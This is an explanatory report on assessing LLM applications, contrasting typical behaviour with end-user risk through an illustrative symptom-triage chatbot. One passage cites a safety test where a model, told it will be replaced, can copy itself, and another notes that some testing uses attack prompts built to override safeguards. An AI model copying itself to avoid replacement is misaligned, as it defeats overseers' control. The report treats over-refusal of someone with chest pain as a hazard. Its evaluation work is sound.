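# Assessing LLM applications: typical behaviour on realistic tasks and risk to end users

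## The two questions an application assessment answers

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and generates new text in response to input from a person or another program. Most people use a model through an application, which combines the model with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer, which users normally never see), any documents that the software looks up and adds to the conversation, tools the model can operate, filters that block some inputs and outputs, and a user interface. A bank's customer-service chat and a homework tutor may run on the same model and still behave quite differently.

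Assessing an application involves two questions. The first is about its typical behaviour, or what it usually does with the problems people bring to it. The second is about its end-user risk, or how likely it is to harm its users and how severely. An application can do well on one and badly on the other.

An invented chatbot recommends rest at home, a doctor's appointment or emergency care to people who describe their symptoms. It handles 200,000 conversations a month, and in 2% of them (4,000) the person has a medical emergency. The developer must choose between two versions. Version A answers 96% of all conversations well but tells 10% of the people with emergencies to wait, or 400 a month. Version B answers only 93% well but tells 2% of the people with emergencies to wait, or 80 a month. Version A has better typical behaviour, but version B is safer because it tells 320 fewer people with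 emergencies to wait each month. All these figures are illustrative.

### Why a score for the model does not settle either question

Most published test results for LLMs come from benchmarks: fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, which testers usually run on the model alone. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference about ability and not a direct reading of it. They write the observed result on a question as a sum:

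observed score = underlying ability + s(phrasing) + r(settings) + g(context) + random error

The settings include how much randomness the software allows in the choice of words, and the context includes the system prompt. Random error averages out over many questions, but the other three terms may not, because they push results consistently in one direction. If testers run a benchmark with an empty system prompt, and the finished application uses two pages of instructions plus retrieved medical leaflets, the context term has changed and testers can't tell from the benchmark score by how much.

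Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, make a related point about agents, which are models that software has connected to tools so that they can act. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and then have the model pick a response. In one of their examples, the model is told in a short paragraph that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it has the chance to copy itself. An agent really in that position would receive colleagues' lunch arrangements, a fire safety policy, a folder listing and, somewhere among them, an email about a version update. The two cases differ in their inputs, the available actions, the interaction with the surroundings and the processing inside the system. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the matter is open.

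A symptom chatbot without tools is closer to the bare model than their agents are, so the gap is probably smaller there. Some gap remains because people with chest pain do not write tidy case descriptions.

### Typical behaviour as a distribution

Typical behaviour is the spread of outcomes that an application produces in ordinary use. It depends on the use distribution, which is the mix of people, requests and circumstances that occur in practice. In a pilot evaluation of chatbots, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the term "context" for a similar idea, which covers users, their goals and tasks, and their environment.

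Suppose an assessor sorts the cases into kinds, numbered 1 to n. Let w stand for the share of conversations that belong to a kind, and q for the average quality of the application's answers to it. The mean quality is then a weighted sum:

mean quality = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ, where the weights add up to 1

For the chatbot, two kinds of case are enough, emergencies and everything else. If an emergency counts as well answered whenever the chatbot does not tell the person to wait, version A scores 0.90 on emergencies and about 0.961 on the rest. Emergencies make up 2% of cases, so its overall score is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.961, or about 96%. Version B scores 0.98 on emergencies and about 0.929 on the rest, which gives 93% overall.

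| Illustrative month | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Good answers | 192,000 | 186,000 |
| Emergencies | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Emergencies with advice to wait | 400 | 80 |
| Other poor answers | 7,600 | 13,920 |

The mean depends on the weights as well as the scores. If the same chatbot served an out-of-hours telephone service, a larger share of conversations would be emergencies, and B's mean would move closer to A's. Emergencies would have to make up about 29% of conversations before B's mean overtook A's. At any plausible share for a general symptom checker, A has the better mean.

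The mean is also only one summary of the spread. Jo and Wilson give the example of an algorithm that detects a rare disease, where accuracy misleads because nearly everyone is healthy. The chatbot's average quality can mislead in the same way because emergencies are rare. A third version that told every user with an emergency to wait, but handled everything else perfectly, would average 98%, higher than both A and B, and nobody should release it.

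### End-user risk as probability and severity

End-user risk is the probability that using the application harms the person using it, combined with how severe the harm is. This follows *Framing Risk* (2023), an excerpt from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which the agency is now revising. *Framing Risk* defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, good or bad. End-user risk covers only harm to the person using the application, while NIST also counts harm to groups, organisations, society and the environment.

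NIST leaves open what the function is. The simplest choice is to multiply the two quantities for each hazard (a kind of failure that could lead to harm) and add up the results:

risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₖsₖ

Here p is the probability of harm through a given hazard and s is the severity of that harm. The formula looks like the one for mean quality, but severity has no upper limit. Quality scores run from 0 to 1, so no single bad answer can weigh more than any other.

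If each ordinary poor answer from the chatbot (a vague reply, a needless trip to the doctor) counts as one unit of harm, and advice to wait in an emergency counts as s units, version A produces 7,600 + 400s units a month and version B produces 13,920 + 80s. The two are equal when s is just under 20. Anyone who thinks that telling a person with a heart attack to wait is more than twenty times as bad as a vague answer about a cold should therefore regard B as less risky. If s is 1,000, A carries more than four times B's risk. The calculation is crude, since it treats every poor answer as a harm when many will do no damage, but it shows that the ranking depends on a judgement about severity. An assessor should make that judgement openly.

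*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) divides risk assessment into three tasks: identifying hazards, estimating how frequent they are and analysing their consequences. The paper is about criminals misusing LLMs, but its general criticism also applies to assessing LLM applications. Measuring what a model can do identifies hazards and partly estimates their frequency, but doesn't analyse their consequences.

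### What a system can do and what it does

Both questions concern what happens in use, whereas capability is what a model can do at its best, when prompted well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define capability roughly as what the model would usually succeed at if it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. A model may be able to recognise a heart attack from a careful description and still miss one in an ordinary conversation, because the person mentioned the arm pain after two other things and the system prompt required short, reassuring replies.

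Psychologists made this distinction long before LLMs existed. Lee Cronbach divided tests for selecting staff into tests of maximum performance, such as a test of mental ability, and tests of typical performance, which investigate "not what the person can do but what he does" (quoted in Klehe and Latham, 2008, *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*). Later researchers applied the distinction to work itself. People show their maximum performance when they know someone is evaluating them, have instructions to do their best, and can stay focused because the evaluation is short. They show their typical performance when none of these conditions holds and someone observes them over a long period. Klehe and Latham stress that these are two ends of a continuum.

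Some evidence supports the distinction. Klehe and Latham studied 167 business students whose classmates rated their teamwork, and found that ability predicted both typical and maximum performance, while motivation predicted only typical performance. Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart* describes an experiment in which 138 volunteers spent an hour and a half looking up product prices on retailers' websites. Under maximum-performance conditions, the volunteers tried harder, and their knowledge and skill became better predictors of how well they did. So a short, closely watched test mostly measures ability.

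A benchmark resembles a test of a person's best performance. Its questions are clear, its tasks are short, and testers may have tuned the prompt to get the highest score. In people, the gap between best and typical performance comes largely from motivation, whereas in an LLM application it has plainer causes: muddled wording, missing facts, long conversations and a badly written system prompt. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) describes measures of typical behaviour as ones in which people report what they would commonly do. Self-reports from an LLM are suspect because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue, a model's description of how it would act is just another output, and nobody has shown that it matches what the deployed system does, so the assessor has to observe the behaviour.

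Recent work on AI has taken up the same distinction under the name of propensities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, define these as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour, such as biases or stylistic preferences. More capability is never a handicap, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak for the task. They therefore give each task a lower limit l and an upper limit u on some tendency, and model the chance of success, apart from a scaling factor, as a product:

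chance of success ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the system's tendency, a sets how sharply success falls at the limits, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The product is high when θ lies between the limits and low outside them. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second factor approaches 1, leaving the standard model for capabilities.

The symptom chatbot's replies about crushing chest pain need a minimum level of caution and can hardly be too cautious, but too much caution about a common cold sends people with runny noses to hospital. Versions A and B could therefore run on the same model, with the same medical knowledge, and differ only in that B's system prompt demands more caution. That change would correct the answers in 320 emergencies a month but make 6,320 other answers worse, and no test of medical knowledge would detect it.

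To test their model, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prompted LLMs from six families to be more or less inclined to, for example, take risks or make claims about things they did not know. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. The gain depended on the task. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* that the tendency to make claims without knowledge helped prediction on benchmarks where half of the questions had no answer in the accompanying text, and that many tendencies are irrelevant to a given task.

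Their own contribution is a set of 28 propensities with 8,376 test items, each meant to be sensitive to only one propensity. The instruments are still coarse. A second model judged which levels of a propensity each item called for, without seeing the intended answer. It matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. The more important limit for assessing an application is that each item deliberately isolates one propensity, while typical behaviour depends on all the propensities and capabilities together and on the actual mix of cases.

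### Best, average and worst prompt

The gap between capability and typical behaviour is easy to see when researchers keep a task fixed and change only the wording of its instructions. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) rewrote the instructions for 25 tasks in roughly 200 ways each and compared LLMs across the rewordings. Ten of the tasks were simple word exercises, and 15 came from a collection of particularly hard problems. They define a model's maximum performance as its score with its best instruction, and its average performance as its mean score over all the instructions. On a task about rhyming words, two models tied for first place with a maximum of 0.74 but averaged 0.17 and 0.15.

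The right performance figure depends on who controls the prompt's wording. A developer who will use one fixed instruction for every input can search for the best one, and Mizrahi and colleagues recommend maximum performance for that purpose, with a check on fresh examples to avoid overfitting to the test set. Average performance shows how well a model handles varied phrasing. Both figures matter for a chatbot, because the developer fixes the system prompt while users write whatever they like.

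In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested how the wording of users' requests affects performance. They wrote ten fluent paraphrases of each realistic request and had a stronger model compare the replies with its own, so that a score of 50 meant parity. Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model of that period, averaged 29.18 over all wordings, 54.86 on the best wording of each request and 9.38 on the worst. The worst wordings differed from model to model, with almost no overlap across all the models tested, so an assessor cannot reuse a list of bad phrasings from one system on the next.

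The models in both studies are long obsolete, so the size of these gaps is no guide to current systems, but the difference between the three statistics does not depend on the models. The best prompt's score estimates capability. The average is closer to typical behaviour, but it counts every paraphrase equally, while real users use some wordings far more often than others. The worst prompt's score does not measure risk, because it reflects neither how likely users are to get a bad reply nor how much harm that reply would do (a dreadful birthday poem hurts nobody), but it can show an assessor where to look.

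### What each question requires of the evidence

To estimate typical behaviour, an assessor needs a sample that represents the use distribution, but it can be modest in size. With 1,000 randomly drawn conversations for each version of the chatbot, the difference between 96% and 93% would usually be detectable, since its standard error is about one percentage point. But each sample would include only about 20 emergencies, in which version A would be expected to wrongly advise two people to wait and version B fewer than one. Those numbers are too small to choose between the versions, and rarer failures would not appear in the sample.

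Measuring risk requires a deliberately unrepresentative sample. If the assessor gathers 1,000 emergencies, version A should tell about 100 of the people to wait and version B about 20, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the average quality on this set, 90% for A and 98% for B, would wrongly suggest that B is the better everyday product. To turn the emergency results into a risk, the assessor has to weight each version's failure rate by the 2% share of emergencies in the use distribution.

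Assessing risk also requires evidence about the people who use the application. The 400 emergencies that version A mishandles each month might be spread evenly over its users or might fall mostly on those who write in a second language, and the total doesn't show which. NIST warns that harms may affect sub-groups differently and that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young add that safety is a property of outcomes, not just of outputs. A man with chest pain who reads that he can wait until Monday may still go to hospital because his daughter insists, and grading the chatbot's replies does not show how often that happens.

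## Describing the application, its users and the harms to look for

Before collecting any conversations or emergencies, an assessor has to settle which application is under test, who uses it and which of its failures could hurt them. The first step is therefore a short written description, which records six decisions:

1. the exact version of the application, with its components
2. the intended use, and other uses that the developer can foresee
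3. the users
4. the comparator, which is what those users would rely on without the application
5. the hazards
6. the results that will count as a pass or a fail

The assessor has to describe the users before listing the hazards, because the hazards depend on who the users are. Suggesting ibuprofen for a sore back is harmless to most adults but hazardous to people on blood-thinning drugs. The pass and fail thresholds come last because they depend on both the hazards and the comparator.

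### Fixing what is under test

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) recommends writing down the model version, its settings and the interface the assessors will use. A developer can change the settings, the system prompt or the document collection without changing the product's name, and results for last month's configuration may not hold for this month's.

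The record should include the components around the model because they can alter its safety. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) gather earlier evidence of this in *Measuring What Matters*, which describes how Singapore's Government Technology Agency tests its own chatbots. Qi and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the data are harmless and nobody intends the effect. An and colleagues (2025) found that adding retrieved documents can make a model's answers less safe. Zheng and colleagues (2024) and Lu and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to a system prompt, or to its length, can compromise safety.

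Goh and colleagues give the direction of these effects but not their size. A size measured on one model with one set of documents would be a weak guide to another anyway, so the assessor should measure it on the application itself by running the same cases with and without a component. For example, version B of the symptom chatbot might tell 20 of 1,000 people with emergencies to wait, but only 8 when the developer switches off the retrieved medical leaflets (both figures are illustrative). The leaflets would then cause most of the failures, perhaps because a leaflet on indigestion matches the words "burning" and "chest". A test without retrieval would have found less than half of the real failure rate.

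For this reason Goh and colleagues treat the whole application as a black box. Testers send it messages through a single connection, as a user would, and judge only the replies. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends the same approach, which it calls output testing, in its voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The kit draws on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications. IMDA adds component testing for when the outputs are poor. If the chatbot tells someone with a heart attack to wait, output testing reveals the failure but not its cause. The model may have misjudged the symptoms, the search may have fetched the wrong leaflet, or a filter may have deleted the sentence about calling an ambulance. The AI Verify Foundation, which ran the pilot with IMDA, also concluded that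 testing outputs alone may not be enough and that checks at intermediate points help developers find faults.

Deciding where the application ends can be hard. *Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, a 2026 case study from a Singapore testing sandbox, covers a feature of the jobs website JobStreet. When a job seeker opens an advertisement, an LLM compares it with their profile, explains how well they fit and suggests how to stand out. AIDX Tech, an outside testing company, used an LLM to invent candidates in three sectors. SEEK, which owns JobStreet, paired them with real advertisements and ran the feature in a copy of its live environment.

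To check for invented facts, AIDX wrote 100 candidate profiles and 900 reworded versions, split each explanation into claims and compared them with the input. To check for bias, it created about 5,000 profiles that varied only in race, gender, language, education or the prestige of past employers, and had a second LLM judge how much the explanations differed. The work took 40 days of AIDX's time and four of SEEK's.

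Only "validated" candidates see these explanations. A separate system decides who is validated, and the testers left it out of scope, so the bias test compares only people who receive an explanation. If the validation system rejected older applicants or people with employment gaps more often, those rejected would receive no explanation, and the test could still find no bias. Nothing in the case study suggests that this happens, but the tests could not have detected it. AIDX also did not test for age, marital status or disability, although Singapore's fair-employment guidelines cover all three. It is unclear whether it tested for religion, which is listed with race among the tested attributes in one passage and among the untested ones in another. The case study contains no scores, so outsiders can judge the test design but not how the feature performed.

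Assessors have to leave some things out, because testing costs money and other teams own some of the components. They should record which harms could go unnoticed as a result.

### Uses, users and the comparator

The statement of intended use should be specific enough that someone could disagree with it. "Provides health information" is too vague. A better statement is "Recommends rest at home, a doctor's appointment or emergency care to an adult who describes their own symptoms", which excludes children, prescriptions and diagnoses.

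People will still use the chatbot in those ways. Parents will describe a baby's fever, some users will ask how many painkillers they can take, and others will write during a mental-health crisis because the chatbot is available in the middle of the night. Goh and colleagues advise developers to consider how use may differ from the typical case and decide whether the resulting risks are acceptable. The assessor can then test each foreseeable use or check that the application reliably directs the person elsewhere.

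The description of the users should focus on facts that change the risk, such as their age, illnesses, first language and access to other help. Derczynski and colleagues point out that the same output can be high-risk for one audience and low-risk for another. For example, a false statement matters to a reader who wants political information but hardly matters to one who is writing a novel. Derczynski and colleagues suggest asking what users expect in the situation, what they will type, and what they will do with the output. The description should also give the expected share of each kind of case and the source of that figure, because the shares serve as weights when calculating average quality. Before launch the shares are estimates, and the assessor should label them as such.

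Whether an application appears to help or harm its users can depend on the comparator. Suppose that a nurse's telephone line wrongly tells 5% of callers with emergencies to wait, and that 15% of people with emergencies who search the web decide to wait. Version A of the chatbot, with a 10% failure rate, is better than the web and worse than the nurse. If 70% of the chatbot's users would otherwise have searched and 30% would have phoned, the average failure rate without the chatbot is 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 5%, or 12%. Version A beats that average but doubles the failure rate for those who would have phoned. These figures are illustrative, but the same problem can arise in real applications whenever users have unequal alternatives, and a single average comparator hides it.

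### Building the list of hazards

Derczynski and colleagues distinguish a hazard, such as a swimming pool, from the harm it may cause, such as a drowning. One way to list hazards is to start from a general catalogue and narrow it to the application. Goh and colleagues begin with published lists of AI risks, such as the MIT AI Risk Repository, and the laws that apply to the organisation. They then consider how each risk would appear in the application. A manufacturer of aircraft parts may care little about hateful text and a great deal about a wrong technical specification, while the maker of a virtual companion may have the opposite priorities. Legal, product, technical and compliance staff review the result.

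Goh and colleagues keep the list usable by including only concrete, present-day harms and splitting a category only when its parts need different remedies. For the symptom chatbot, missed heart attacks and missed strokes can share one entry if the remedy for both is a more cautious system prompt. Emergencies that the chatbot misses because the person writes in a second language need a separate entry, since the remedy might be translation.

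The agency's own list has three main categories: undesirable content, specialised advice and political content. It divides specialised advice into domains such as law, finance and medicine, so that testers can skip the medical tests for a biology tutor. To test two public chatbots against the list, the team wrote 1,600 basic prompts and used attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones. The safety score is the share of prompts that receive a safe reply.

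Two features of this method need changing before it can be used to assess risk to end users. First, its list mixes harms to users with harms to the agency, such as political content that could damage trust in a neutral civil service. Second, the team often treats a refusal as a safe answer because, for example, a refund chatbot may be expected to avoid conversations about self-harm for liability reasons. For a symptom chatbot, refusing to answer someone with chest pain is itself a hazard. IMDA addresses this by having testers check whether an application has become too cautious, as well as checking for undesirable content and leaked data, which are two of its five standard risks. The other three are inaccuracy, biased decisions and vulnerability to prompts that attackers design to override the safeguards.

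The second approach builds the list from individual risks. Derczynski and colleagues propose a "risk card" for each one, reusable across applications. A card names the risk, places it in existing classifications, and cites evidence or a realistic scenario. It also records who could be harmed and how, what must happen for the harm to occur, and a sample prompt with the harmful output. Their card for hate speech lists psychological harm to the reader, social harm to the group under attack and legal harm to the publisher. To assess an application, a team picks the relevant cards and chooses assessors who know the subject. The assessors probe the system by hand and record both successful and failed attempts. A card for the symptom chatbot might contain the following.

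| Field | Illustrative card |
|---|---|
| Risk | Under-triage: recommending less urgent care than the case requires |
| Who suffers what | The user, physical harm from late treatment |
| What has to happen | The emergency is real, the user believes the advice, nobody overrules it, and the delay makes the outcome worse |
| Scenario | A woman mentions a tight chest after describing a cough and a poor night's sleep |
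| Harmful output | Advice to rest and to book a doctor's appointment next week |

The third row is the most useful for estimating end-user risk because it lists the steps between a bad answer and an injured person, each of which has its own probability.

Manual probing is slow, but Derczynski and colleagues accept this because automated graders miss some harmful text, work poorly in many languages and go out of date. The cards' greater weakness is that they require evidence or at least a credible scenario, and Derczynski and colleagues advise against writing one for a risk with no clear evidence of harm. This keeps the collection credible but means it covers few new hazards.

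Whichever method an assessor uses, someone has to decide whether a general risk applies to the particular application, and the reasons often go unrecorded. In November 2026 Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *LITMUS*, tried to attach documentary evidence to that decision. Their program takes a description of the use and one of the 24 risks in the MIT classification, and forms the claim that the risk applies to the use. An LLM breaks the claim into smaller ones, each about one part of the use. The program searches the web for each smaller claim, and a probabilistic model estimates whether the texts it finds support it. The final score is a proportion:

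score = number of supported claims ÷ number of claims

A score above 0.5 counts as support for the risk.

Tirupathi and colleagues tested LITMUS on 200 real incidents, which an LLM had rewritten as descriptions of planned systems with the incident left out, and on 120 pairs that ChatGPT had generated so that the risk should not apply. LITMUS recognised 196 of the 200 real risks and wrongly flagged 33 of the 120 others, for an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.91. GPT-OSS-120B, an ordinary LLM, scored 0.92 on the same question without any search. The results differed more when the researchers reworded the claim to state that the risk did *not* apply. LITMUS's false alarms fell to 11, but it missed 23 real risks, while GPT-OSS-120B missed none but its false alarms rose to 55.

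Leaving a hazard off the list is usually worse than including an irrelevant one, because an assessor can delete an irrelevant entry in a minute, but nobody will test for a hazard that isn't listed. LITMUS's sources are therefore a stronger reason to use it than its accuracy. When the researchers checked 75 citations from the ordinary model, only a third matched the title of a real paper, whereas LITMUS links to pages its search has found.

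Those pages are not always relevant. In one incident, the property company Zillow closed a division after inaccurate price predictions. The search returned papers about accurate price-prediction models, and the program concluded that the evidence contradicted the risk. In another example, it gave a tool for analysing vehicle fleets a 0.98 probability of exposing people to toxic content, based on a general remark that training data from the web contain toxic text. LITMUS also treats a lack of evidence like evidence against a risk, so an undocumented hazard looks the same as an irrelevant one. Tirupathi and colleagues recommend treating such results as gaps in the evidence and separately asking experts to anticipate new hazards.

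Deciding which harms to look for is partly a value judgement, on which equally informed experts can disagree. When three experts checked 50 of LITMUS's results, pairs of them agreed 87% of the time on whether the risk scenario fitted the intended use, but only 67% of the time on whether the evidence was relevant and 62% on whether the program had interpreted it correctly. Searching more widely would not settle the value judgements. LITMUS does not estimate how likely or severe a harm is, or how it differs between groups of people. Somebody has to decide whether a needless ambulance trip counts as a harm when the patient has to pay for it, and how many such trips are acceptable to avoid missing one heart attack. The description should name the people who made those decisions, and preferably some of them should be users.

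### Setting thresholds before testing

The first of IMDA's three steps, before testing and analysis, includes setting thresholds. IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis application needs greater accuracy than one that answers customer enquiries. Goh and colleagues are less strict about thresholds. They think general guidance on what is "safe enough" is hard to give and suggest using the first test results as a baseline for improvement.

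That baseline is useful for comparing versions, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to release one. A team that has just learned that version A tells 10% of people with emergencies to wait can easily settle on a limit of 12%. The comparator gives a limit that doesn't depend on the application's own score. If the nurse's line makes the same error 5% of the time, the developer can commit to doing no worse.

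The limit should also allow for chance. With 45 failures in 1,000 emergencies, the measured rate is 4.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 6% (the 95% confidence interval). A stricter rule requires the upper end of that interval to be below 5%. The assessor should decide in advance how to count technical failures. The JobStreet case study warns that in many applications a crash or timeout happens to block a harmful reply, and nobody can then tell whether the system refused or broke. A person with chest pain gets no advice in either case, so a missing reply should count as a failure.

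NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft, sets out a more general procedure. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation following the framework assembles its own assessment, a "TEVV-Athlon", from Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages:

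1. *Articulate and organise*: the organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them.
2. *Define and construct*: it decides what to measure and builds the tests.
3. *Apply and measure*: it runs them.
4. *Synthesise and interrogate*: it interprets the results for the people who have to make a decision.

The six decisions in the written description belong to the first two stages. Marks, a consultant on technology risk, approves of the lack of a standard list of tests and highlights NIST's warning about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it. Thresholds create this risk, since a developer can tune a system prompt until the application handles the test emergencies but still fails on others. Marks therefore wants managers to ask what an evaluation did not test before they rely on it.

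NIST published the draft on August 7, 2026 and accepted comments until October 6. It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December, so organisations that adopt the framework now should expect its terms to change.

### The symptom chatbot on one page

Versions A and B can share a description because they differ only in their system prompts. Every detail and figure in it is illustrative.

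| Item | Description |
|---|---|
| Versions | A and B, both frozen on the same date. Same LLM and settings; B's system prompt demands more caution |
| Components | System prompt, a search over 400 medical leaflets, a filter that removes drug doses, and a website and phone app. No tools |
| Intended use | Recommends rest at home, a doctor's appointment or emergency care to adults who describe their own symptoms |
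| Foreseeable other uses | Questions about children, medicine doses or somebody else's symptoms; messages during a mental-health crisis |
| Users | Adults in one country, 15% of them writing in a second language. 200,000 conversations a month, 2% of them emergencies (estimate from a pilot) |
| Comparator | Web search for about 70% of users, a nurse's telephone line for about 30% |
| Hazard 1 | Under-triage of an emergency |
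| Hazard 2 | Under-triage of an emergency because the person writes in a second language |
| Hazard 3 | Sending people to emergency care who do not need it |
| Hazard 4 | Advice that conflicts with a user's medicines, such as ibuprofen with blood thinners |
| Hazard 5 | A refusal, crash or timeout during an emergency |
| Hazard 6 | No direction to urgent help for a person at risk of suicide |
| Pass: typical behaviour | At least 90% good answers in a random sample of conversations |
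| Pass: hazards 1, 2 and 5 | Together, fewer than 5% of emergencies, at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The same limit applies separately to people writing in a second language |
| Pass: hazard 3 | At most 10% of people without an emergency |
| Pass: hazards 4 and 6 | No failures in 300 test cases for each; a doctor reviews any failure before the team decides on release |
| Who set the limits | Two emergency doctors, the product manager and four patients, before testing |
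| Left out, and what that could hide | Speech input, which the phone converts to text. If the phone mishears "chest", the chatbot never receives the symptom, and tests with typed messages would not show it |

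## Building test tasks that resemble real use

The written description lists the symptom chatbot's hazards and likely users, but testers still need cases to run. These can come from the application's own records, public collections of conversations, professionals who adapt tasks from their daily work, or writers who invent cases. Each source has gaps, so most assessments need more than one.

### Where the tasks come from

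Usage logs, an application's records of its own conversations, are the most realistic source of test tasks because they preserve users' misspellings, omissions and stray details. They also show how common each kind of request is. For example, *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a study by Costa-Gomes and colleagues of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot. Nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions, and such questions became more frequent in the evening and at night. An assessor who knew this would check what a symptom chatbot advises when the doctor's office is closed.

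A new application has no logs, and even a busy one may have recorded only a few cases of a particular rare emergency. Logs also contain private information. Deleting names may not be enough to protect a user who mentions an unusual illness and a small town, and sending messages to an outside company's model for grading discloses that information again. Where the law and users' consent allow it, developers can also replay whole logged conversations with a new model.

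Public collections avoid some of these problems. Hua, Na and Ayubcha built the CARE-Bench benchmark from existing collections of medical dialogues, online consultations and doctors' follow-up questions. An LLM rewrote each one as a patient's account that unfolds in up to three stages, checked the draft against the original and revised it. A doctoral student in public health screened the cases the model flagged, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement. They kept 500 cases but acknowledge that the rewritten patients may be clearer and more cooperative than real ones.

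The greater worry with public material is leakage, where a model has seen the test cases during training and may reproduce the answers. CARE-Bench therefore has a restricted set of 61 test cases, which researchers receive only if they agree not to pass them on, and a similar public set of 62. If a future model does much better on the public set, leakage is a likely reason, but the comparison needs more cases to be reliable. One of the first models tested had scores that differed by 11.3 points between the two sets (on an F1 scale from 0 to 100), when the benchmark was too new for leakage to be a plausible cause.

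Invented cases are usually vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a person and a problem. They raise no privacy issue and can cover anything the writers think of. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) selected 28 combinations of psychiatric condition and kind of risk, such as self-harm or danger to dependants. GPT-5.4 wrote a vignette for each combination at each of four levels of urgency, and a psychiatrist checked all 112. Such an even spread would be very hard to find in logs.

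The weakness of this approach is that the writer also decides the right answer. When 50 clinicians rated the vignettes, pairs chose the same level of urgency only 63% of the time, and at least 75% of the clinicians agreed on a level for just 62 of the 112 vignettes. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies according to the original labels, but 8.1% of the cases that the clinicians had clearly rated as emergencies.

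| Source | Realism | Coverage of rare cases | Privacy | Risk of leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Highest | Poor, and none before launch | Serious, especially for health | Low if the developer keeps them private and does not train on them |
| Public collections | Fairly high, though their users may differ from the application's | Patchy | Depends on how the collector obtained them | High |
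| Professionals' own work | High for the work itself, lower for messages from the public | Good within the chosen jobs | Employers' and clients' secrets | Low until someone publishes the tasks |
| Invented vignettes | Lowest | As good as the writers make it | Little or none | Low until someone publishes them |

A sensible test set for the symptom chatbot would take ordinary conversations from pilot logs and use invented cases for the rare hazards, with the invented patients writing like the real ones in the logs.

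### Professional work: the design of GDPval

For applications that help people with their jobs, the best-known set of realistic tasks is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, these are the highest-earning occupations in each sector that people do mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. There are 1,320 tasks, an average of 30 per occupation, and each requires a real work product, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation.

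To score the model, an expert in the field receives the task and ranks two unlabelled products, one from the model and one from a human professional. The headline figure is either the share of comparisons that the model wins or the share that it wins or ties. Readers need to check which, because a hypothetical model that wins 35% and ties 15% could be reported as scoring either 35% or 50%.

In the first results, experts judged the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the human product in nearly half of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. In OpenAI's later results, the best model won or tied about 74% of the time. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of the benchmark. In early June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led its table with a rating of 1890, ahead of GPT-5.5. The rating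 is relative to other models, so it can't be converted into a share of tasks on which the model equals a professional. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

GDPval's tasks are closer to real work than exam questions are, but The Decoder points out that the model gets only one attempt at each, whereas real clients forget to attach files, change their minds and ask for revisions. GDPval's average score also covers 44 well-paid occupations, so it doesn't reflect how people use any particular product. The maker of a bookkeeping assistant would learn more by asking bookkeepers for 50 tasks from the past month, and how often each kind comes up, than from the model's overall score. The blinded comparison with a professional is worth copying because it builds a human baseline into the test. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and kept the rest private, which limits leakage.

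### Sampling each kind of case separately

An ordinary random sample of the symptom chatbot's conversations contains too few emergencies to study. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the conversations into groups, called strata, and drawing a fixed number at random from each. The assessor then combines the results, weighting each stratum by its share of all the conversations.

Suppose the assessor tests version A on 500 ordinary conversations and 500 emergencies. It answers 481 of the ordinary ones and 450 of the emergencies well. The raw average is 931 out of 1,000, or 93%, but this would match real use only if half of all conversations were emergencies. Weighting the two scores by the real shares of ordinary conversations and emergencies, 98% and 2%, gives an average of 96%.

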